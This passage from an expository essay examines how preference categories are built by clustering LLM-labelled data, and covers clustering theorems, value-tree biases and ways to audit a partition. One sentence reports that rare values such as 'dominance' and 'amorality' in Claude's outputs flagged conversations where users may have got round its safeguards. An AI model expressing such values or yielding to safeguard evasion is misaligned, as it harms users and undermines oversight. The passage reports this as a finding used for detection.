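Here xᵢ is the embedding of name i, and μ with the subscript c(i) is the centre of that name's group. The software starts with k centres, assigns each name to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its names, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The designer has to choose k in advance, and every name goes into exactly one group, however badly it fits.

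Huang and colleagues used these groups only as a starting point. A language model then proposed broader categories for each group and its neighbours, removed duplicates, and assigned every name to the best-fitting category.

Embeddings measure how similar two preference names are as text, which doesn't show whether the preferences go together in people's choices. "Saves money" and "saves time" may well get similar embeddings, although Ruth sometimes has to trade one for the other. Schwartz's circle, by contrast, is based on how people's ratings of the values go together. A cluster of similar names therefore needs a separate test before a system treats it as a domain.

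A language model then names each cluster, and a bad name can mislead anyone who uses the category later. One of Vodrahalli and colleagues' categories is called "Environment", but its examples are "tone and emotion" and "tone and reassurance". The "Concise" category includes "simplified explanation", though a simple explanation is often longer than a technical one. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Both Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also had people review the clusters and rewrite unclear names.

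The last stage is a check by people. The table compares the three studies.

| Stage | Vodrahalli and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data after filtering | 18,319 comparisons | 308,210 conversations | 5,728 dilemmas |
| Labeller | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Distinct names | 4,469 | 3,307 | 2,288 |
| Groups | 230, cut to 21 | 266, 26 and 5 | 175, 33 and 4 |
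| Check by people | 50 paid raters | Six reviewers | Two of the researchers |

### Do 21 categories cover 89% of preferences?

Vodrahalli and colleagues cut 230 categories to 21 by keeping only those that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons (about 183). The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), followed by conciseness and relevance (15% each). These figures total more than 100% because most comparisons have two reasons.

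The paper's main claim is that the 21 categories capture over 89% of the total, but it describes that total in three ways. In the summary, it is the variation in preferences between individuals; in a diagram, it is the original dataset; and in the main text, it is the 4,469 distinct names. The last description doesn't match the paper's tables, where the 21 categories contain 2,752 names, or about 62%. The first doesn't fit either, because the method pools everyone's votes without comparing individuals. The 89% figure is most likely the share of the data that the categories cover, counting a name each time it occurs.

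This is much weaker than explaining 89% of why people's preferences differ. A category can apply to half of all comparisons and still explain little about any of them. For instance, a labeller could write "quality" beside every vote and cover the whole dataset. The 6% that Wojtowicz and colleagues reported for chatbot replies measured variation instead of coverage, so it doesn't contradict the 89%.

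The 1% cut-off also removes preferences that are rare but important. Suppose Ruth is allergic to peanuts, and her log of 500 dinners shows that she has turned down a dish with peanuts three times. Her allergy falls below the cut-off of five dinners, although it should override everything else in the log. Huang and colleagues kept rare values and found them useful. A few of Claude's values were undesirable, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and most of these appeared about 0.01% of the time. A 1% cut-off would have removed them, but they helped identify conversations where users might have got round Claude's safeguards.

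To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States and gave each of them 20 comparisons. The raters saw a question, both answers and which answer had won, then ticked every reason they thought explained the result. They had six options:

- the reason GPT-4o had given for this comparison
- a reason from the same category and topic
- a reason from the same topic
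- a reason from the same category
- a reason from anywhere in the data
- "other reason(s)"

The raters chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. They also chose reasons from the same category more often than random ones, even when both came from the same topic. This is evidence that the categories group similar reasons, because a reason written for one comparison seemed to fit another comparison in its category.

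The raters ticked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, but this doesn't show that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of all real human preferences, as the researchers infer. Each rater saw five specific reasons, one of which GPT-4o had written for that comparison, so the low figure mainly shows that raters found something plausible on the list. The raters were also guessing at other people's motives, and were no better placed than GPT-4o to know why someone had voted for an answer.

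Three language models given the same test picked GPT-4o's reason more than 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower rate among humans to noise in the survey. The gap could also arise because language models make similar judgments about why people like an answer. In that case, using one model to check another would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

Categories can also mean different things in different topics. In computing questions, "concise" often refers to short code or a brief description of code, while one of the detailed reasons from another topic is a "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". Someone who likes one-line programs may still want a long discussion of a poem. How often each category applies also varies. Humour hardly ever matters in computing questions but is much more common in the arts, where accuracy and clarity come up less than average.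 A system that uses these categories for an individual should therefore store the topic with each preference.

The categories have practical uses. GPT-4 ranked first overall in the Chatbot Arena data but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5. When the researchers trained a model only on comparisons labelled "concise", its answers became about 60% shorter. Other categories worked less well. The researchers trained two models on each of the 21 categories, and an automated judge found a significant improvement in 14 of the 42 cases and a significant decline in three. One decline was for "clarity", the most common category. A category that broad may contain too many different preferences for a model to learn any one of them.

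### Choosing the number of categories

The 1% cut-off lets the data affect how many categories remain. Huang and colleagues instead fixed the number of top-level categories in advance and used a formula to set the size of the levels below it, and Chen and colleagues copied this approach. If L is the number of levels, including the original names at the bottom, and n is the number of items at a level, then:

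$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor. Chen and colleagues had 2,288 names and wanted four levels with four categories at the top, so the factor is the cube root of 4 / 2,288, or about 0.1205. The first grouping should have 2,288 × 0.1205, or about 276 clusters, the next about 33, and the top level 4. With eight categories at the top, the factor would have been about 0.152 and the levels would have had about 347, 53 and 8 clusters.

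| | First grouping | Second grouping | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 4 at the top | 276 | 33 | 4 |
| Formula with 8 at the top | 347 | 53 | 8 |
| Reported by Chen and colleagues | 175 | 33 | 4 |
| Formula for Claude's values, with 5 at the top | 380 | 44 | 5 |
| Reported by Huang and colleagues | 266 | 26 | 5 |

The formula uses only the number of names and the designer's two choices, so it would give the same counts for any 2,288 names, whatever they referred to. Some of the reported numbers are lower because both teams removed duplicates. Chen and colleagues merged clusters with identical or very similar labels, which probably explains why they have 175 clusters instead of 276. If so, more than a third of the clusters given by the formula were too similar to others to keep separate.

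Chen and colleagues say they chose four top-level categories to make the framework clear and cover all the values. The four are Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. They point out that these correspond closely to the four ends of Schwartz's two oppositions: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and concern for others.

The match in number isn't evidence for either scheme, because the researchers asked for four clusters. The match in content is more interesting, but GPT-4o named the clusters, and its training data very probably included descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Huang and colleagues asked for five categories and got practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. Their categories may differ because of the data as well as the number requested, since people often use Claude for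 work that needs careful analysis.

Merging categories can also hide conflicts. On the forum where people ask women for advice, the fourth most common conflict in the 33-category version was between security and stability. The top level puts both in one category, Security & Stability, so a dilemma between them no longer looks like a conflict. Chen and colleagues then tested which values three language models favoured when they chose between the options in each dilemma. They used only the four top-level categories and counted only dilemmas between different ones. The models favoured Exploration & Growth over Benevolence & Connection, but this analysis couldn't show whether they favoured security over stability.

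The assistant could lose something similar in Ruth's log. If it filed "saves money" and "saves time" under "practicality", her walk to the cheaper grocer and her taxi to the concert would both count as practical. It would then have no record that she put money first on one occasion and time first on the other.

### Categories from experts

Experts can instead write the categories before anyone looks at the data. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) did this in *ABench* to test how well language models respect Chinese values. They used official frameworks and sociological literature to divide values into social order, survival and the progress of civilisation. They then split these branches into seven, four and five core values respectively, and split those 16 into 158 narrower ones. The branches have different numbers of core values because the experts divided each one according to its content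 instead of using a formula.

An expert list can include something important that seldom appears in a log. A dietitian writing categories for the assistant would start with allergies, even if they rarely came up. The list also stays the same when the data change, which makes it easier to compare people or track one person over time.

Its weakness is that it reflects the experts' sources. A list based on official frameworks will contain the values that officials wanted to promote, and it may leave out some that people act on every day. Ruth's wish to use up leftovers, for example, might not appear on a dietitian's list. Such a list also doesn't show which categories matter to a particular person.

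The two approaches can be combined. Yao and colleagues worked both from the top down and from the bottom up to build a list of 15 broad topics and more than 100 narrower ones. Participants then chose situations to answer questions about from those they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from others. An assistant could similarly start from a short expert list, add categories from the log, and let Ruth delete the ones she doesn't recognise.

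### Features from inside a model

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can use it to find categories without asking a labeller to guess the reason for each choice. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into a reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*.

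When a language model processes a text, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer list of feature strengths, sets all but the strongest to zero, and approximately reconstructs the original list from what is left. Because it can use only a few features for each text, training tends to make each feature respond to one kind of content. In the larger model that Zhang and colleagues used, a list of 4,096 numbers becomes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

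The reward model then gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight, the score for answer y to prompt x is:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

To find out what a feature represents, GPT-4o reads passages that activate it and writes a description. One feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. Both were among the features associated with answers people preferred.

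Unlike a labeller's explanation, these features produce the score, so a developer can change one weight and see which answers score higher or lower. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted on the texts they were targeting but hardly changed on others. In the Chatbot Arena study, by contrast, "clarity" is a plausible reason for a vote, but nobody tested whether a clearer answer would have changed the vote.

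But the features explain the reward model's scores, and the people whose choices trained the model may have chosen for other reasons. The designer still chooses the layer, the number of features and how many can be active, and a language model names the features. Some features are active so rarely that there is too little text to describe them from.

Autoencoders can nevertheless reveal something that a labeller might miss. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small add-on that turned a language model's features up or down to fit a set of recorded preferences. They also had software sort the features, picking out "alignment" features, such as honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as lists and punctuation. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted the preferences,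 where a higher number means a worse fit:

| Model | All changes on | Alignment changes off | Style changes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Larger | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

The add-on depended much more on style than on honesty or safety, especially in the smaller model. A labeller who explains a vote by "clarity" or "thoroughness" may therefore sometimes be responding to a neat list. But this result depends on how well the software sorted the features. The software's agreement with manual labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

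### What agreement between raters shows

Studies of this kind often support their categories by reporting that people agree with them, which can mean several things. Reviewers for Huang and colleagues accepted the values the model had found for Claude in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked. But the reviewers had seen the model's answer, and they might have accepted many different answers. Huang and colleagues also say they didn't measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

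Two members of Chen's team reviewed 800 of the values that GPT-4o had named, along with its explanations, and both accepted 92% of them. In a harder test, they independently assigned 458 of the 2,288 names to one of the four top-level categories and agreed on 423, or 92.4%. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as the model stability score in the kidney study.

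The two raters' kappa was 0.896, which implies that they would have agreed on about 27% of the names by chance. The clustering matched the raters on 96.7% of the names they agreed on. That figure excludes the 35 names they disagreed about, which were presumably the hardest. Of all 458 names, both raters and the clustering agreed on about 409, or 89%.

The raters agreed often enough to show that the names fit the four categories, though outsiders might agree less often because the raters had helped design the framework. But the raters could only choose among these four categories. They might have agreed just as often with five categories, or with four different ones, so their agreement can't show that these four are the right ones.

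Suppose two people sort Ruth's dinners by whether she eats them from a bowl or a plate. They would agree almost perfectly, but the assistant would learn very little about what to suggest on Friday. If they sorted the dinners by whether each one reminds Ruth of her grandmother's cooking, they would agree little more often than by chance. Ruth could easily sort them that way herself, though, and if she cooks those dishes whenever she has had a bad day, that category would be more useful to the assistant.

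## How a partition adds bias, and how to audit it

Someone could sort Ruth's dinners by crockery, by cost or by whether they remind her of her grandmother, and each sorting would fit the same log. Each is a partition, a division of choices into groups that don't overlap. No model can find the right partition from the choices alone. It also has to assume something about how similar two choices are, how to turn similarities into groups, and which choices reflect what a person wants, and a separate theorem addresses each of these steps.

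Bias here means favouring some groupings over others before seeing the data. It isn't necessarily a fault, since a model without any couldn't predict Ruth's next dinner from her previous ones. In practice, it matters whether the assistant would have treated her differently under another equally reasonable assumption.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that if we measure similarity by counting the classes that two things share, every pair of different things is equally similar, so the count can't serve as a neutral measure. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make a duckling and a swan as alike as two swans.

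Take lentil soup, stew and a taxi to a concert. There are eight possible classes of these three things:

- the empty class
- soup alone, stew alone, and the taxi alone
- soup and stew, soup and the taxi, and stew and the taxi
- all three

Soup and stew belong together in exactly two classes, the one containing just those two and the one containing everything. Soup and the taxi also share exactly two classes, and so do stew and the taxi. With n things, a class that contains a given pair may include or leave out each of the others, so every pair shares the same number of classes:

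$$\text{classes shared by any two things} = 2^{\,n-2}$$

Among twenty dinners, any two share 262,144 of the 1,048,576 possible classes.

The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the assumptions needed to draw a conclusion about resemblance from this count. One is that every possible description, including "is soup or a taxi", corresponds to a real property. Another is that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. If both are true, a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie, so Blumson concludes that at least one of the assumptions must be rejected.

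Blumson argues against many versions of the reply that "is soup or a taxi" isn't a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, allowed properties joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that on this view each thing would have at most one property, so no two different things would resemble each other. Quine (1969) thought such replies were circular, because if only significantly similar things can share a property, we need to know which things are similar before we can say what the properties are.

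Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to the natural or important ones. Suppose the assistant counts the class of soup and stew five times because both are food, and counts every other class once. Soup and stew then score 6 for similarity, and the other pairs score 2. But Ruth also values stew because the leftovers save her from queuing for lunch, and the taxi because it gets her to the concert sooner. If the assistant instead gives the extra weight to saving time, stew and the taxi become the most similar pair. Ruth cares about both food and time, so the assistant can't tell from the list of classes which weighting to use.

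Weighting classes by simplicity can also add bias, though it might seem more neutral. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each class by the length of a computer program that generates it, with shorter programs counting for more. This would probably favour "food" over an arbitrary list of purchases. But it would give little weight to dishes that remind Ruth of her grandmother, because a program would probably have to list them one by one, even though Ruth can recognise them at once.

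Categories can also agree on every past case and differ only on future ones. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) brings the ugly duckling theorem and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman under one general theorem. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In the same way, "soup until next January and curry afterwards" fits Ruth's past weeknights as well as "soup" does. To predict soup for next February, the assistant has to prefer the description "soup" before February comes.

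Software that groups the names of preferences always has built-in weights. An embedding determines whether "saves money" is closer to "saves time" or to "eats cheaply". A designer who downloads an embedding adopts its weights, usually without having seen them. But once someone has fixed the features and their weights, Ruth's choices determine which of her dinners are close together, so the theorem doesn't make the rest of the process arbitrary.

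### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even with distances between all the choices, software still needs a rule for turning them into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers three properties that such a rule might be expected to have:

- Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, just as it shouldn't matter whether someone measures in inches or centimetres.
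- Richness means that every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency means that the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

Kleinberg proved that no rule has all three properties. To see why, suppose a rule for grouping soup, stew and the taxi did have them. By Richness, some set of distances makes the rule put each item in its own group. Let these distances be 4 between soup and stew, 7 between soup and the taxi, and 9 between stew and the taxi. Each of these is a distance between groups, so by Consistency the items stay separate if the distances grow.

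Suppose the real distances are 1, 5 and 5. Multiplying them by ten gives 10, 50 and 50, which are all larger than 4, 7 and 9, so the rule keeps the items separate. By Scale-invariance, it must also keep them separate at 1, 5 and 5. The same reasoning works for any distances, so the rule can never put soup and stew together, which contradicts Richness.

Kleinberg also proves, more generally, that a rule with Scale-invariance and Consistency can't produce both a partition and a finer version of it, even from different distances. If it ever returns the two groups food and money, it can never return the three groups hot food, cold food and money.

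A rule can have any two of the properties. Single linkage is a procedure that starts with every item alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Which property it lacks depends on when it stops:

| When merging stops | Properties it has | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| When a set number of groups is left | Scale-invariance and Consistency | Richness |
| When the next gap is longer than a set distance | Richness and Consistency | Scale-invariance |
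| When the next gap is longer than a set fraction of the largest distance | Scale-invariance and Richness | Consistency |

The usual method, k-means, lacks Richness because the designer fixes the number of groups, and Kleinberg shows that it lacks Consistency too. His proof uses one large group and one small one. Suppose a log contains 100 reasons about food and five about money. Any two food reasons are 1 apart, any two money reasons are 0.1 apart, and each food reason is 1.1 from each money reason. If the designer asks for two groups, k-means separates food from money. The sum of squared distances to the group centres is then about 99, whereas splitting the food reasons would give 104. (In this version, each centre is one of the reasons.)

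Now suppose the food reasons form two halves, hot meals and cold meals, and the distance between reasons in the same half shrinks to 0.1 while all other distances stay the same. Keeping food together now gives a sum of about 51, but splitting it gives 7, so k-means makes hot and cold meals the two groups and puts the money reasons in with them. Ruth's concern about money no longer has its own category because her tastes in food became more distinct.

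Most replies to Kleinberg reject Consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, describe six groups that move apart until they form three widely separated clusters. The six groups are no worse than before, but three groups now describe the data better, and Consistency rules out switching to three. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) raises a similar objection: under Consistency, the divisions inside a group can be exaggerated without limit and the result stays the same.

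Ackerman and Ben-David apply the three properties to a score for partitions instead of to the rule that picks one. The three are then compatible, because Consistency requires only that a partition's score doesn't get worse when its groups tighten and move apart. One of their scores divides each item's distance from the centre of its own group by its distance from the next nearest centre, then averages the results. An item that is 1 from its own centre and 4 from the next scores 0.25, and lower is better. Such a score can help a designer compare partitions, but it measures how clear the gaps between groups are in a particular embedding, which may have little to do with Ruth's priorities.

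Kleinberg himself considered weaker versions of Consistency. If the change in distances is allowed to split groups further, the three properties still conflict, but a rule can nearly satisfy all three, producing every partition except the one where each item is alone. If the change is allowed to either split groups or merge them, the conflict disappears.

In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) require the groups to stay the same only if the best number of groups does. They choose that number with the elbow method, which finds where adding a group gives the largest proportional fall in the clustering objective. If the objective is 100, 40, 10 and 8 for one, two, three and four groups, the largest proportional fall is from 40 to 10, so they choose three. Single linkage meets their requirement on any data.

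According to Cohen-Addad and colleagues, k-means passes when the groups are far apart and similar in size. Their theorem requires each item to be more than 5.3 times as far from every other centre as from its own, and no group to be more than one and a half times as large as another. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) goes further with a version of k-means that has all three of Kleinberg's properties on well-separated data, though it acknowledges that the required gaps are very large.

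Preference data may seldom meet these conditions. For example, the categories that Vodrahalli and colleagues found for chatbot answers varied greatly in size. Designers can still use clustering, but the theorem means they can't defend a partition just by saying that the software found it, because someone chose the rule and its stopping point.

### Preferences and mistakes

A good grouping of Ruth's choices might still be a poor grouping of her preferences, because some of the choices may be mistakes. Eating chocolate late at night could reflect what she wants, or it could be a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell preferences from mistakes by behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

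They describe a person with two unknowns. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to what the person wants. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three very different accounts would all predict exactly what Ruth does, including her Friday curry:

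| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always takes the best option |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
| To avoid doing what she does at each moment | She always takes the worst option |

Researchers often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three accounts in the table are barely longer than that description, so they are among the simplest available.

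Simplicity also can't separate a sensible account of someone's preferences from its opposite. Suppose Ruth likes curry and usually chooses what she likes. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, we get an account in which Ruth hates curry and usually chooses what she hates. This second account makes the same predictions and needs only a few more symbols.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest, but they would have to know that account first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complex than the simplest ones. A sensible account would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed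 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to define what counts as irrational, and people's judgements of this differ between cultures and sometimes change on reflection.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that the possible loss is large without assumptions about how someone chooses. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Ruth's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

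Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A designer might assume that what Ruth says on a calm afternoon is better evidence of what she wants than what she eats at midnight. The chocolate would then count as a lapse because of an assumption the designer didn't learn from her choices.

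### Prediction and natural abstractions

In all three theorems, absurd possibilities count the same as sensible ones, but a designer could reasonably reply that testing predictions on new data separates them. A model that separated Ruth's workdays from her rest days matched 90% of her lunch choices, and one that pooled them matched 66%. If the assistant separated odd dates from even ones, it would presumably still match about 66%. Odd dates and workdays are equal if we only count classes, but only workdays help to predict her next lunch. The category "soup until next January and curry afterwards" will also predict badly once January comes.

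If the world has regularities of this kind, different learners may find the same ones. The researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A standard example is a gas in a container. Most details of its molecules' positions make no difference to anything far away, and a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, contain nearly everything a distant observer could use. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner, including people and machines, to arrive at similar summaries because the summaries depend on the system being observed.

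Thrift might be a summary of this sort. Knowing that Ruth is thrifty could help us predict her groceries, her holidays and her phone contract without a record of every purchase. If so, a model trained only on prices and another trained only on what people say about themselves should both learn something like thrift.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence because they have learned from much of the same text. For the same reason, the match between Schwartz's values and the categories of Chen and colleagues proves little. Finding the same groups in shopping records that contained no descriptions would be more convincing.

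Even real convergence would leave two problems. First, different partitions can be good at predicting different things. Sorting Ruth's dinners by ingredients might predict what she eats next week, while sorting them by purpose might predict what she does when the cheaper grocer closes. Second, every learner might find a category of things Ruth does when she is tired, but this wouldn't show that she wants an assistant to encourage them. Someone who behaved exactly like Ruth but hated everything she chose would have the same category. Prediction can therefore eliminate most partitions, but the designer still has to choose among the rest based on what the assistant is for.

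### How grouping influences people

The way a designer groups things can change how people answer, as well as how their preferences are sorted. In an experiment published in 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective in a value tree more weight when the tree described it in more detail. This is called splitting bias.

If the assistant asks Ruth how much "health", "money" and "company" matter, she may give each a third of the weight. If it splits "company" into "time with family" and "time with friends", she may give those two more than a third between them, although together they mean the same as "company". The extra detail might remind her of something she had overlooked, in which case the new weights are better. But she might also give company more weight only because it is now listed as two items instead of one.

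Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb found a related effect in 2005, which they called partition dependence. When people divide money or choices among a fixed set of options, the result varies with how the options are grouped, because people tend to spread the money or choices evenly across the groups.

The effect can be large if someone divides a budget equally among the options shown. Suppose Ruth has £60 a month for evenings out, and the assistant lists Bach, jazz, opera and film. An equal split gives each £15. If the assistant instead groups the first three under "music", an equal split between music and film gives film £30. Most people wouldn't split the money exactly equally, but even a partial tendency towards equal shares would move money from music to film.

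This creates a loop in a system that learns from choices. The designer's menu leads Ruth to spend more on film, the log records the spending, and the assistant raises its estimate of how much she likes film. The partition then seems to predict her choices well, partly because she made them from a menu that used it. To detect this, the designer could show randomly chosen households the same options under different headings and compare what they pick.

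### How one split can reverse a recommendation

Splitting a category can reverse a recommendation even if the person's preferences don't change. Suppose the assistant compares two plans for Ruth's Saturday. Plan X is a walk and a home-cooked dinner alone, and plan Y is a restaurant meal with her sister and some friends.

| | Health | Money | Company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
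| Plan Y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends X. Now its designer splits "company" into "family" and "friends", and each plan keeps its old "company" score in both new categories.

| | Health | Money | Family | Friends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Plan Y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The assistant now recommends Y by a wide margin. Equal weights seem neutral, but they gave company a third of the total in the first table and half in the second. If w is the weight on company and health and money share the rest equally, the two plans tie when:

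$$0.75(1-w) + 0.2w = 0.35(1-w) + 0.9w$$

This gives a w of about 0.36. A weight of one third on company is just below that, so a small increase reverses the recommendation.

The designer can fix the arithmetic by giving family and friends a sixth each, so that company keeps its original third. Plan X then wins again, by 0.57 to 0.53. But this doesn't solve the problem if the weights come from Ruth. She might give company a third when it is one item, but give family and friends 20% each, or 40% in total, when they are listed separately. Plan Y would then win by 0.57 to 0.53. To find out which weights reflect her view, the assistant could show her both sets and ask whether seeing family and friends listed separately had reminded her of anything.

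The same effect can occur when researchers use categories to describe a language model. For every pair of top-level categories in the Reddit dilemmas, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each of their three models chose the option that served category i over the one that served category j. The overall winning rate of a category is the plain average of its results against the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il}\right)$$

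Each opponent counts for a third, whether the two categories met in fifty dilemmas or a thousand. Splitting one opponent in two therefore gives it more influence over everyone else's average. Suppose a model has these invented results:

| | Against growth | Against achievement | Against security | Against benevolence | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | – | 45% | 50% | 70% | 55.0% |
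| Achievement | 55% | – | 55% | 60% | 56.7% |

Achievement has a higher win rate than growth. If we split benevolence into kindness to family and kindness to friends, and each gets the same results that benevolence did, growth's win rate rises to 58.8% and achievement's to 57.5%. Growth now comes first, although the model's choices haven't changed and it still chooses achievement over growth in direct comparisons.

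In the real data, the difference between Exploration & Growth and Achievement & Impact wasn't statistically significant for any of the three models, so their order could easily depend on how the categories were drawn. Benevolence & Connection had a significantly lower winning rate than each of the others for all three models. That result probably depends less on the categories, but the significance tests can't confirm this. They resampled the data with the four categories fixed, so they measure how much the results might vary with different dilemmas, not with a different partition.

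The overall winning rates also depend on the mix of forums. A forum where people ask women for advice supplied 3,095 of the 5,728 dilemmas, or 54%. All three models favoured security more often and growth less often there than on the careers forum, so a larger share of career dilemmas would probably have raised the overall winning rate for growth. Publishing the result for each pair of categories, with the number of dilemmas used to calculate it, would let readers see which conclusions depend on the averaging.

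### Auditing a partition

Every partition depends on assumptions, so an audit should change those assumptions and see whether the partition changes. Chen and colleagues did a partial audit. They reversed the order of the two options in each dilemma, and about 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same. They also had people check the labels. These checks test the models' answers and the sorting of values into four categories, but not whether other reasonable settings would have produced different categories.

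Suppose a company has used the logs of many households to build four categories for its assistant. Its auditor should rerun the process several times, changing one thing each time: the language model that names the reasons, the embedding, or the number of categories. One rerun should change only the random starting point, because k-means can give different groups from different starts. That rerun shows how much variation to expect when nothing important has changed.

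The auditor then needs to measure how well two partitions agree. Category names are a poor guide, since "thrift" and "value for money" may contain the same choices. A standard measure, the adjusted Rand index, ignores the names and looks at pairs of items. Let T be the number of pairs that both partitions put together, a and b the numbers that each puts together, and N the number of all pairs. Then:

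$$\text{agreement} = \frac{T - ab/N}{(a+b)/2 - ab/N}$$

Here, ab/N is the number of pairs we would expect both partitions to group together by chance. A score of 1 means the partitions are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

We can try this on six of Ruth's choices, sorted by type and then by purpose:

| Partition | Groups |
|---|---|
| By type | Stew, omelette and fish; the walk to the grocer, the taxi and the Bach concert |
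| By purpose | Stew and the walk (to save money); omelette and the taxi (to save time); fish and the concert (for pleasure) |

Of the 15 pairs, sorting by type puts six together, sorting by purpose puts three together, and no pair is together in both. The score is −1.2 divided by 3.3, or about −0.36, which is worse than chance. Both partitions are sensible, and Ruth would recognise either. Low agreement shows that the choice of method matters, but not that one of the partitions is wrong.

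High agreement isn't enough either, since splitting one category leaves most pairs as they were but can still reverse a recommendation. The auditor should therefore run the assistant with each partition on the same past situations and count how many recommendations change. The results might look like this, with invented figures for 200 situations:

| What the auditor changed | Agreement with the original partition | Recommendations that changed |
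|---|---|---|
| Only the random start | 0.91 | 4 |
| The embedding | 0.74 | 9 |
| The labeller | 0.52 | 11 |
| Eight categories instead of four | 0.60 | 38 |

In this example, changing the labeller rearranges the categories most but has little effect on what the assistant does. Changing the number of categories affects almost one recommendation in five, so the company should examine that choice first. The auditor should also check what the changed recommendations were, because recommending one peanut dish to someone with a peanut allergy would matter more than thirty swaps between two soups.

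The company also needs to know whether the categories help with people it hasn't studied. The auditor should set aside some households before anyone labels the data, because a household whose reasons helped to form the categories isn't a fair test of them. After the assistant has seen a few choices from each of these households, the auditor can compare the accuracy of its predictions using the categories, no categories, and random groups of the same sizes. The random groups are needed because adding categories gives the model more parameters, which can change its accuracy even if the categories mean nothing.

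Suppose a model predicts 71% of choices with the real categories, 69% with no categories, and 68% with random groups. The real categories then add two percentage points over no categories and three over random groups. To judge whether this could be luck, the auditor should resample whole households instead of single choices, since choices from the same household tend to be alike. The auditor should also report results separately for different kinds of household, because a partition built mainly from couples with children could improve the average while making predictions worse for people who live alone.

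The people whose choices the company has sorted should be able to see the labels and contest them. Their acceptance is weak evidence, because vague labels such as "enjoys good food" fit almost anyone. To check for this, the auditor can mix in labels from other people's logs without saying which are which. If Ruth accepts 18 of her own 20 labels and 17 of 20 that belong to strangers, her approval is weak evidence for the categories. It would be much stronger evidence if she accepted only five of the strangers' labels. Her answers may still vary with the order of the questions, so it's worth asking about some labels twice.

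People can also find faults that the other checks would miss. Suppose the assistant correctly groups the dishes that Ruth cooks after a bad day and labels them "comfort eating". The group might reappear in every rerun and predict her dinners well, but Ruth might object that she cooks these dishes to remember her grandmother. Correcting the label wouldn't change the group or the predictions, but it could change advice that the assistant bases on the label, such as a suggestion to have a salad instead.

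## Deciding which preference governs when they conflict

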